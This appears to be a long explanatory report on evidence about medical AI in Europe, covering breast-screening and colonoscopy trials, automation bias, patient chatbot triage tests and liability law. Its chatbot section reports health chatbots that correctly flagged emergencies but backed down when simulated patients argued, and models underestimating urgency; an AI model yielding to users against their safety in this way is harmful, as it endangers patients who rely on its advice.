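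Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity whether or not those cancers were dangerous, which limits the sensitivity figures as evidence of benefit. If the AI group had the same number of interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78.5%, so around 70% of the improvement doesn't depend on a fall in interval cancers.

The result least open to doubt is the saving in work. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, because most mammograms needed one reading instead of two. Even a reader who discounts all the extra cancers is left with a screening programme that performed about as well with far less reading. For a country short of radiologists that is a large benefit. (A programme that already uses a single reader wouldn't save anything this way.)

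MASAI tested one program in one country's screening system, and firms keep changing their software. In the study of software versions, the version MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, while a newer one did so for 93.5%. Under the Swedish reading rule, the newer version would send about half as many of those cancers to a single reader. This update was an improvement, but another could make the software worse, and nobody will repeat a trial of 106,000 women for each release.

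### Colonoscopy with the program switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

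AI that marks possible growths on the screen generally raises this rate. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants, in which the rate rose by a fifth. Most of the extra growths found are tiny, though. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a recent randomised trial, doctors found about as many advanced adenomas with AI as without it. Doctors who use AI also remove 11% to 39% more growths that could never have become cancer, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. No randomised trial has yet shown that using AI leads to fewer bowel cancers or deaths.

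In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when doctors used to such a program work without it. Four Polish centres introduced one in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The date of each examination then determined whether the program was on or off, so the doctors alternated between working with and without it.

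The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the program. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the doctors had the program, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648. The drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the rate fell at all four centres. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the program's prompts become less focused and less motivated when they have to search unaided.

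That may be right, but the paper also reports that on the days with AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of 734 patients, down from 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. If their skill had stayed the same and the program had helped as much as it did in the randomised trials, the figure should have been about 34%. Either the doctors had become worse on AI days as well, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas.

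The difference between the two periods may reflect a change in the patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the free capacity to examine people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The reason for the examination was not recorded for more than a third of all patients, so statistical adjustment could not correct for it. Doctors with nearly twice the workload may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

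The study also gives little sign that doctors missed the most dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, and the doctors found six cancers before the change and eight after, though these numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

Budzyń and colleagues also point out that in many randomised trials of AI, the same doctors work both with and without the program. If using it makes them worse when they work without it, the trial overstates the program's benefit, because part of the measured difference comes from a decline in the control group.

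### Replies and later studies

In a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguished automation bias from a slower process they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other things, as they did after calculators arrived. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails. They recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice without it.

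Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori answered that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, had also urged caution about blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea differently. Mori had also worked on the earlier study. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after its removal, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

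| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they were using AI. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed were 7% lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range excludes a fall as large as the 31% in the Polish study, but not a smaller one. The two studies also measured slightly different things.

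The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may wear off once doctors stop using the program. This is only modestly reassuring, because hospitals normally keep the programs they buy. Their doctors are likely to be in the same position as the Polish ones, working with AI most of the time and without it when the system fails or when they work at a clinic that doesn't have it.

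*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examined that kind of mixed use at one Japanese centre, where half of the examination rooms had the program. Over three years, in 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI didn't decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also wrongly attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

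A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a more negative conclusion from the Japanese data. Doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the program distracts doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the difference may mean that sicker patients were in the rooms without AI, despite the matching. If the letter is right, the adenoma detection rate is a poor measure of whether AI protects patients.

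Together, these studies make a lasting loss of skill seem less likely than the first headlines suggested, but they don't rule out a temporary loss.

### When the program is wrong

Experiments on automation bias have found larger effects. In one that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

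How much this matters for patients depends on how often the program is wrong. A drop of 60 points means 18 fewer correct ratings per 100 mammograms if 30% of the suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, but only about one fewer if 2% are. The radiologists also knew that their answers would not harm any patient. The experiment is good evidence that even experts follow bad advice, but a poor basis for estimating how many cancers they would miss at work.

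A program can also mislead its users when it misses a problem. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the program failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was tiny and contained far more errors than normal. Still, this is probably the more common danger for someone using the fracture reader, because an unmarked X-ray looks like a healthy one.

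Wrong advice can mislead doctors whether it comes from AI or a person. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either AI or a human expert, the doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount. A hospital that replaces a second radiologist with a program therefore needs to know which of the two gives wrong advice more often.

Reliance on AI varies widely between professions and tasks. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI and followed it more when it was right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* probably describes the same study, and reports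 that wrong advice still made participants less accurate than when they worked alone. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosing autism were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40% when it was wrong.

Doctors can also rely on AI too little. Sánchez reports a randomised trial that gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, as they worked through complex written cases. The doctors with access scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors with access scored lower than the model, but some may have dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

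MASAI avoids part of this problem because it measured the radiologists and the program working together. Any mistakes radiologists made by trusting the program too much are already in the results, and the screening still found more cancers.

### Patients for whom AI works less well

Kluge's other worry in Lisbon was that a biased algorithm would misdiagnose someone. The best-documented case of bias in Sánchez's review involves an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care rather than diagnosing them. It chose patients by predicting how much they would cost. Researchers audited it with data on 49,618 patients, of whom 6,079 were Black. Because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill patients of other races, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of those selected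 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs accurately, but its builders had chosen the wrong thing to predict, and a doctor using it had no way of noticing. A diagnostic program could have a similar flaw, but this audit can't show how often that happens in European hospitals.

There is some direct evidence for mammography, and it is mostly favourable. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour, so screening works less well for women who have a lot of it. Among MASAI participants with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). This was about nine percentage points below the average for all participants screened with AI, and about 14 points below the average for those screened without it. Gommers and colleagues broke sensitivity down by age, density and type of cancer, but a breakdown by ethnic origin or income would test Kluge's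 concern more directly.

Accuracy can also depend on who operates the equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators used ultrasound with AI on the same five patients. The program's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators, and AI did not improve the advice on whether to take a biopsy. Five patients are far too few for a firm estimate, but if the result holds more widely, a patient's chance of a correct diagnosis could depend as much on the clinic's staff as on the data behind the program.

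### What incident reports would miss

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI is named as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites. These claims are still allegations of harm, and AI may turn out to have made no difference.

Such cases will be difficult to count. NHS Resolution's *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)* records a request for all claims since 2014 in which software or AI was a primary cause. NHS Resolution listed the request under the three causes in the title, none of which is specific to AI. If the fracture reader and a doctor both missed a broken wrist, a claims handler might well file the case as an ordinary missed diagnosis.

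Incident reports are good at catching what somebody notices, such as a program that crashes or attaches a result to the wrong patient. Most of the harms in the studies above would escape them:

- The difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers became visible only because the Swedish researchers had a control group and followed the women for two years.
- A woman who has surgery for a cancer that would never have harmed her will probably believe that screening saved her life.
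- The Polish patients whose adenomas may have gone unnoticed had their colonoscopies with the AI switched off. The device didn't malfunction, so its maker had nothing to report.

A bad program can go undetected for a long time, as one did in the US. Hundreds of hospitals there used a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the overall pattern almost impossible to spot.

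England's health safety investigators are so far looking into AI programs that listen to consultations, not AI used for diagnosis. Their interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, called these programs an example of technology that is accelerating while its safety implications are "not fully understood" (Taylor, 2026, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*).

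### Coimbra and Türkiye

Kluge, who offered Coimbra as proof that the technology works, also credited AI there with shorter waits in primary care and emergency departments, but he gave no figures and named no study. The claim is plausible. Testing it would require waiting times from before and after Coimbra adopted AI, ideally compared with those at a similar hospital that did not. Shorter waits alone wouldn't show that patients are better off, because a program that wrongly clears an X-ray also shortens the wait. A test would therefore also need to count the fractures found only when patients returned.

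The Swedish trial offers some support for the other example from Lisbon, breast screening in Türkiye. How much depends on whether Turkish radiologists use a comparable AI program under similar reading rules, and on how they read mammograms before. The Swedish trial compared using AI with having two readers for every mammogram. Where there are too few radiologists for that, AI might help even more than it did in Sweden, but this would need its own evaluation.

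### Are missing rules to blame?

None of these studies compared hospitals with good rules to hospitals with poor ones, so none can show that a lack of rules harmed anyone. The Swedish radiologists got their results in 2021 and 2022, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. But they followed a fixed procedure for who read which mammogram, and researchers checked what happened to the women afterwards.

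The Polish centres were also taking part in an organised trial, but detection still fell. If AI was the cause, the problem was how people respond to a helpful machine, and a national strategy would probably not have prevented it. Requiring a doctor to oversee the program isn't enough either, because overseers in the experiments on automation bias accepted its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of the program's output don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

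The sepsis model fits Kluge's argument better. An independent evaluation before purchase would probably have revealed its flaws, but no one required the hospitals to wait for one. The EU has stricter approval rules for most diagnostic software, but they still rely mainly on the maker's own evidence.

The harms seem to arise mostly from how firms build the tools and how clinicians use them, and they can continue unnoticed because no one has a duty to measure results. Rules can also cover the tools' design. In September 2026 the UK's National Commission on AI in health care recommended that the British device regulator advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people behave when they use a product. Benneyworth welcomed the recommendation.

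Hospitals can start measuring the effect of their AI programs now. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first opinion, the program's result and the final decision. By comparing these records with each patient's eventual diagnosis, a hospital could count how often clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the program's result, and how often they did the reverse.

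## Whether patient chatbots are safe

A doctor who reads an X-ray with AI can overrule the program, but a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain at night usually has nobody to check the answer. Half of the countries in the 2025 survey use chatbots "for patient engagement and support". WHO/Europe gave a single figure for all of these chatbots, although some kinds are much riskier than others.

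### Kinds of chatbot

Chatbots that handle bookings and reminders need little medical judgement. The main danger is that a patient gives "crushing chest pain" as the reason for an appointment and the program books a routine visit days later instead of directing the patient to emergency care.

Follow-up chatbots contact patients after they leave hospital. In England, some NHS hospitals use an automated telephone assistant called Dora to ring people after cataract surgery and ask about pain and eyesight. These patients have all had the same operation, so Dora only has to recognise a few complications.

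Symptom checkers have a harder task because they must assess how urgently an unfamiliar patient needs care. Ada Health's symptom checker has been part of the patient portal of CUF, a large private health care network in Portugal, since November 2021, according to the company's *Information for ESSENCE study participants*.

Patients use general assistants such as ChatGPT for health questions whether or not a health service approves. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. It also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which concerned personal symptoms or a condition. Questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most doctors' surgeries are closed. Some health services hope to use AI as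 a first point of contact. An NHS strategy paper, quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, describes AI as a "new gateway to the healthcare system".

### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested how well general AI assistants help ordinary people and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, according to Reuters (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use. Participants had to say what was probably wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

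The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They identified the condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people without a chatbot, most of whom used a search engine, identified the condition in more than 40% of cases.

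The gap was much smaller for choosing what to do next, which usually matters more for a patient's safety than naming the disease. The models alone chose correctly about 56% of the time, and people using them about 44%. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News that the models have the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from them. His explanation fits the results on diagnosis better than those on what to do next, where the models were wrong more than 40% of the time even when given all the facts.

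The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons why the models helped so little. Users often didn't know what information to provide, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad advice that users struggled to tell apart. In 30 conversations that the researchers read, participants often left out details or got them wrong, and the models sometimes misled them, according to Nature Asia (2026). Some participants ignored a correct suggestion.

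Two participants with the brain haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model advised getting help immediately. The other reported a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room, which could have been fatal. Mahdi said nobody knows why the wording made such a difference, but part of the reason is probably that the second participant never mentioned how the headache started, which a doctor would have asked about. A headache that reaches its worst within moments is a classic sign of this kind of bleed.

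Payne warned that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The headache case shows how, but the trial doesn't show that chatbots made people's decisions worse overall. Chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming the condition, but for choosing the next step, the trial found only that they did no better. The participants were also describing somebody else's illness, which they had read about. A person with a real headache knows how it started, though pain and fear may make it harder to explain.

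### Chatbots that ask questions

History-taking is a large part of a doctor's work. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 1975 study in which doctors who had read the referral letter and questioned the patient already had the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. If a model could ask the same questions, patients wouldn't need to know which details matter.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. It randomly assigned them to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. In one, the user led the conversation, as with most general assistants, while the other four made a point of asking follow-up questions. These four were about 28% more accurate on average, counting an answer as correct if the diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. The versions differed only in their instructions,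 so the improvement didn't require a more knowledgeable model.

The chatbot also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations, but the clinicians could not examine the patients or ask them questions. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional that could be compared with the chatbot's, and the clinicians assessed 517 of those cases. Google's researchers ran the study, which measured diagnosis rather than advice on urgency.

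Newer models still don't reliably ask questions unprompted. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on patients' messages that revealed information in stages. At each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or send the patient to urgent care. Even when instructed to be brief, safe and focused on action, the models prioritized asking in only 33.5% of the cases where that was the right response. The highest score was 50.4 without the instruction and 63.4 with it, on a scale from 0 to 100 that weights the four responses equally.

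One of Hua and colleagues' examples is the message "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 advised sitting down and drinking water, then gave a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, and only then asked some questions. The researchers counted one main action per reply. They used GPT-5.5 both to draft the cases and to classify the replies, though people checked the cases and a sample of the classifications. A doctor might also reasonably give a safety warning before asking anything, but a dizzy person may well not read as far as the questions, a problem similar to the one in the Oxford trial.

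### Missed emergencies and needless alarms

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York had tested it on 60 scenarios, each in 16 variations that changed details such as the patient's race or access to care. Three physicians decided how urgent each case was. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the tool did well on strokes and severe allergic reactions but underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergencies. It also recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home.

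Alerts for people at risk of suicide were also unreliable. They appeared more consistently in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves.

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the test didn't reflect how people typically use the tool, which it keeps updating, according to Pulse. The company also said the tool is built for follow-up questions and was still in limited release, Medical Economics reports. Healthcare Brew (2026) notes that OpenAI has also said ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". This disclaimer is a weak defence, because someone deciding whether to go to hospital needs good advice regardless of it.

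ChatGPT Health did have a limited release. Mount Sinai wrote that about 40 million people used it every day, but that number probably refers to ChatGPT as a whole, which Science News says receives more than 40 million health questions daily. In early 2026 OpenAI did not yet offer ChatGPT Health in the EU, Switzerland or the UK, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. People there could still ask ordinary ChatGPT health questions.

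OpenAI's complaint about the test also has some support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the 51.6% is 33 misses in 64 answers. All 64 answers were about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The rate excludes the strokes and allergic reactions that the tool handled well. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and a doctor who reviewed a sample of answers for the replication disagreed that the asthma case needed an emergency department.

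The replication used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not ChatGPT Health itself. On the original emergency cases, the error rate depended heavily on how the models received the case and had to answer:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Choice of four levels | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
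| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Choice of four levels | 21% |

All the free-text "misses" on the rewritten cases were advice to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't test. The scale had no same-day level, so AI graders recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours".

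The 50% figure therefore probably overstates the danger, at least for patients who read the whole answer and follow it. But ordinary users don't ask a chatbot to choose from four levels, so 17% isn't a realistic estimate either. Across all 60 rewritten cases, the graders judged about 10% of the free-text answers not urgent enough and 12% too urgent.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found a lower rate for psychiatric emergencies, with the chatbots underestimating the urgency of about 5.5% of them. Each chatbot received all the relevant facts in a single message, along with definitions of the four urgency levels, which is more help than most people in a crisis would give. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they missed, so a safety check that relied on low confidence would have caught none of them.

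### How many emergencies would a chatbot miss?

These rates say little about the number of patients at risk unless one also knows how many users have an emergency. Suppose that 10,000 people consult a symptom checker and 2% of them, or 200, need emergency care. If the chatbot misses 16.7% of emergencies, as the six models did with the original wording, the calculation is:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.167 ≈ 33 missed emergencies

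The table repeats it with other rates and other shares of emergencies. The shares are assumptions.

| Share of users with an emergency | Emergencies | Missed at 5.5% | Missed at 16.7% | Missed at 51.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 3 | 8 | 26 |
| 2% | 200 | 11 | 33 | 103 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 55 | 167 | 516 |

A health service can't judge a chatbot by its error rate without knowing where patients will use it. A chatbot that misses half of all emergencies but rarely encounters one can endanger fewer people (26 misses) than a chatbot that misses 5.5% of emergencies on the website of a busy emergency department (55 misses).

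Needless alarms can far outnumber missed emergencies. If 2% of 10,000 users have an emergency and half of the rest could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health's 64.8% rate of needless alarms would send about 3,200 people to seek care they didn't need. According to Healthcare Brew, ChatGPT Health didn't send any of the non-emergency cases to an emergency room, so the burden would mostly be unnecessary appointments, which is still serious for a country short of doctors.

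None of these rates is a reliable forecast. The 16.7% comes from eight wrong answers, all on the same asthma case, and the 5.5% comes only from psychiatric cases. A missed emergency also doesn't always lead to death or injury, because some patients will ignore the advice, or get worse and call an ambulance.

The most important comparison is with the number of emergencies people would miss without the chatbot. If 30 of the 200 people would have stayed at home without it, a chatbot that misses 33 emergencies leads to three more missed emergencies, but if 60 would have stayed at home, it prevents 27. The Oxford trial had a comparison group for this reason, but the tests of ChatGPT Health and its rivals had none.

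### Chatbots with a doctor watching

The best evidence that a chatbot can talk to real patients safely comes from a clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google chatbot, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk. The clinician at the appointment, who wasn't always the patient's regular one, then received the transcript and a summary.

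The physicians never had to stop a conversation. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Evaluators who didn't know which work was AMIE's and which was the clinicians' rated the two about equally overall on diagnoses and treatment plans, though the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. Patients were satisfied, and clinicians said the summaries helped them prepare.

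Even with zero stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 300 in every 10,000. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which gives a slightly lower number of patients, reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six conversations. Without the physicians, those patients would have left with only what the chatbot told them.

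The clinic also screened out many of the hardest cases. Staff had decided beforehand that none of the patients needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Participants had to have English as their primary language and be able to use a device larger than a phone. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that patients ended up healthier. Having a doctor watch every conversation also doesn't save much time, so a health service would need to find out whether lighter supervision works equally well.

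In Portugal, Ada Health and CUF set out to survey 1,000 patients who had used the symptom checker in ordinary care. Patients reported what they planned to do before and after using it, and the researchers checked what they then did. According to Xi's (2026) summary in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, patients were less uncertain and used care more appropriately.

This study is more useful to a health ministry than a score on written cases because the researchers followed people's behaviour. But comparing what patients did with what they had earlier planned to do doesn't show what they would have done after a phone call to a nurse. The company that makes the tool helped to run the study, and customers of a private network may differ from patients of a public one.

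A second evaluation at CUF, *Appropriateness and Utility of a Clinical Decision Support System*, reports on a symptom-assessment tool in routine care. It was part of the follow-up that medical device law requires after a product goes on sale. Developers of most general assistants do not have to carry out this follow-up.

### What a health ministry could control

A ministry has most control over the chatbots its own health services buy. It could require symptom checkers to question patients before advising them, since Breda and colleagues found that this helps even when the model stays the same. It could also ask how often a chatbot misses emergencies and how often it sends people to hospital unnecessarily, because a firm can reduce missed emergencies by sending nearly everyone to hospital.

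Testing should include patients who argue. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system played users in conversations of several turns with three health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots recognised emergencies correctly but then backed down. The developers fixed the problem before releasing the new safety layer or expanding chatbots that were already in use. The fault would have raised user satisfaction scores, because people who don't want to go to hospital are pleased to hear that they needn't. A health service could require a test like this before buying a chatbot and after every major update, though simulated patients may miss some of what real ones do.

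After launch, the service could compare a sample of conversations with patients' later medical records, if privacy law allows. Complaints alone probably wouldn't reveal a pattern if the chatbot missed 8 or even 33 emergencies in 10,000 conversations. The service can also decide where to put the chatbot and how easily patients can reach a nurse. These decisions affect both the share of conversations that involve emergencies and what happens when the chatbot gets one wrong.

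A ministry has much less influence over general assistants. It didn't choose the product, can't see the conversations, and may not know when the developer changes the model. It could still pay for independent tests of the most popular assistants in its country's languages and publish the results. Public advice could also help a little. The Mount Sinai researchers recommend that people with worsening or worrying symptoms, such as chest pain or shortness of breath, seek care directly instead of relying on a chatbot. For less obvious problems, a ministry could tell people to mention when and how suddenly the symptoms began.

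A ministry can also give people alternatives to chatbots. If many people ask chatbots about their symptoms at night because nobody else is available, a phone line staffed by a nurse may protect more of them than another warning about AI.

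## Who is liable when medical AI causes harm

Someone harmed by a wrong answer from a chatbot or an X-ray program may want compensation. WHO/Europe opened its November 2025 press release by asking who would be responsible. It wrote that people expect their doctor or nurse to answer for mistakes, "but AI changes that dynamic". It urged governments to clarify accountability and set up ways for patients to get redress.

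Only 8% of countries have liability standards for AI in health, but the others still have ordinary law. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, a paper on cancer care, describes courts as currently relying on general rules for malpractice, consumer protection and medical devices. The Next Web therefore went too far when it wrote, after the Lisbon speech, that AI works in places that "have not decided who is liable when it does not". But without an AI standard, patients, doctors and insurers may find it hard to predict who would be liable.

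How hard a claim is to win depends on whom the patient sues. Suppose a woman falls on her hand and goes to an emergency department in the EU at night. An AI tool that checks X-rays for fractures marks hers as normal, a tired doctor agrees, and she goes home. But she has broken her scaphoid, a small wrist bone that may not heal without treatment. A year later her wrist is stiff and painful, and she can no longer do her job.

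*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* suggests that the clinician is mainly responsible for following an obviously implausible result, the maker for a system that fails despite proper use, and the hospital for poor testing, training, staffing or monitoring. The fracture case could involve all of these failures.

### Suing the doctor

The details of negligence law vary by country, but the woman generally has to prove that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused her injury. Tiredness is no defence, because courts don't lower that standard for a tired doctor.

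A patient suing a doctor over a missed fracture doesn't have to prove anything about the AI. The X-ray still exists, and a specialist can judge from it whether a competent doctor should have seen the break. WHO's argument that AI's complexity makes fault hard to prove therefore has little force in a claim against the doctor.

AI matters more to the doctor's defence. The doctor might argue that it was reasonable to trust a program that the hospital had bought and a notified body had assessed. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* points out that the profession has not yet developed a standard for using AI, so courts have to apply the general duty of care. It also notes that doctors don't guarantee that a technical device works. For now the defence looks weak, since the doctor was supposed to read the image too. It will get stronger if such programs become clearly better than doctors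 at finding fractures.

The claim could fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Some scaphoid fractures don't show on the first X-ray, in which case nobody misread it. She could still argue that the doctor should have splinted the wrist and repeated the X-ray because of where it hurt. Some scaphoid fractures also fail to heal despite prompt treatment, so the doctor may argue that the delay made no difference.

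This second problem is worse for cancer. In 2005 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim of a man whose doctor had wrongly dismissed a lump as harmless. The delay had cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%, but he would probably have died within ten years anyway. French courts can award part of the damages for a lost chance. Two patients with the same missed tumour could therefore get different results in Britain and France, whether or not AI was involved.

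### Suing the hospital

In much of Europe the woman would sue the hospital, because an employer is liable for the negligence of its staff. She would still have to prove the same things about the doctor, but the hospital is more likely to be able to pay. Some countries make it easier to sue the hospital than the doctor. Under Italy's Law 24/2017, for example, a hospital is liable much as if it had broken a contract, so it carries more of the burden of proof than an employed doctor would.

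She could also blame the hospital. Perhaps it never tested the program on images from its own machines, or gave one doctor too many X-rays to read that night. She would need internal documents to show this, and the hospital could reply that it followed the maker's instructions. EU law didn't clearly require a local test. The AI Act's duties for hospitals should give later patients more definite rules to cite, if those duties survive the revision of device law.

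French administrative courts go further and hold public hospitals liable for defective equipment even when the hospital did nothing wrong. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice accepted this rule in the case of a 13-year-old boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery in Besançon. If French courts also treat the fracture reader as equipment, the woman would have to prove that it was defective, but not that anyone was careless.

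### Suing the maker

Under product liability, which also does not depend on fault, a maker has to pay if a defect in its product caused the injury, however careful the firm was. EU countries have had this rule since the 1980s, but lawyers disputed whether it covered software.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the EU's new Product Liability Directive, settles the dispute over whether software is a product by including it in the definition. The directive covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which left products released that day under neither the old directive nor the new one, so the EU corrected it in May.

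A fracture reader that the hospital bought in 2024 generally stays under the old directive, so for the next few years many patients may not benefit from the new rules. A major update might bring an older program under those rules, but courts will have to decide when it does.

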